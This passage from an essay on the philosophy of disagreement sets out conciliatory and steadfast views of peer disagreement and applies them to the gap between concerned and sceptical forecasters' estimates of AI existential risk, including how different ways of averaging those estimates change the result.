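People tend to apply tests like this more strictly to their opponents than to themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported that people considered themselves less prone to various biases than the average American. Ballantyne discusses whether a person can justify keeping an opinion by accusing those who disagree of bias. The accusation helps only if the person has reason to think he is less biased than they are, and his own impression of his fairness is poor evidence of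 that.

### When equally informed people disagree

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, both usually right, who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. On the *conciliatory* view, which Christensen defends, both should become much less confident in their answers, because each has as much reason to suspect their own arithmetic as their friend's.

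On the *steadfast* view, a person can sometimes reasonably keep a belief even though a peer rejects it. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that someone who has judged the evidence correctly doesn't have to give up their conclusion because a peer has made a mistake. Peter van Inwagen took a similar position on his disagreement with David Lewis about free will. He considered Lewis brilliant and knew that Lewis understood all the arguments, but still thought Lewis was wrong. He suggested that he might have an insight he couldn't put into words, but Lewis could have said the same about himself.

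Conciliation is difficult to apply to AI, even for someone who accepts it, because "meeting halfway" can mean different things. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median concerned participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. The ordinary average of these is about 10 percent. Another common method averages the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. The odds are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, which gives about 1 to 58, or 1.7 percent, roughly a sixth of the ordinary average.

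On the steadfast view, each side should instead go over its reasoning again, and whichever side has judged the evidence correctly can keep its estimate. Both groups more or less did this, since neither moved very far. But they can't use this advice to find out which side is right, and people who have judged the evidence badly will usually feel just as sure as people who have judged it well.

The two groups may not count as peers. Adam Elga, who defends conciliation, discusses two people who disagree about abortion and also about many related moral and factual questions. Neither has much reason to consider the other an equally good judge of the whole subject, so neither has to give the other's view equal weight. Concerned and sceptical forecasters similarly disagree about how far to trust long arguments and what we can learn from the history of species. Someone who thinks the other side reasons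 badly about all these questions could accept Elga's view and still hardly change her estimate.

But this could let anyone dismiss an opponent as a poor judge just for disagreeing. Most conciliationists therefore require the reasons for discounting someone to be independent of the question in dispute. A sceptic could discount a forecaster because most of their earlier predictions had failed, but not because they gave extinction a high probability. This requirement also rules out Bulverism, because the Bulverist starts by assuming that his opponent is wrong.

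Philosophers disagree about whether conciliation is correct, so a consistent conciliationist should become less confident in it. Like other kinds of deference, conciliation can also hide how many people reached similar conclusions independently, unless everyone records their own estimate before seeing the others'.

One of Hanson's readers suggested that disagreement about AI lasts because so few facts can bring people's starting assumptions together. The reader thought that historical and scientific results did this better for climate change, bioterrorism and even nuclear war. Two friends who disagree about a restaurant bill can use a calculator, but people who worry about AI and sceptics would first have to agree on what to measure and what each possible result would mean.
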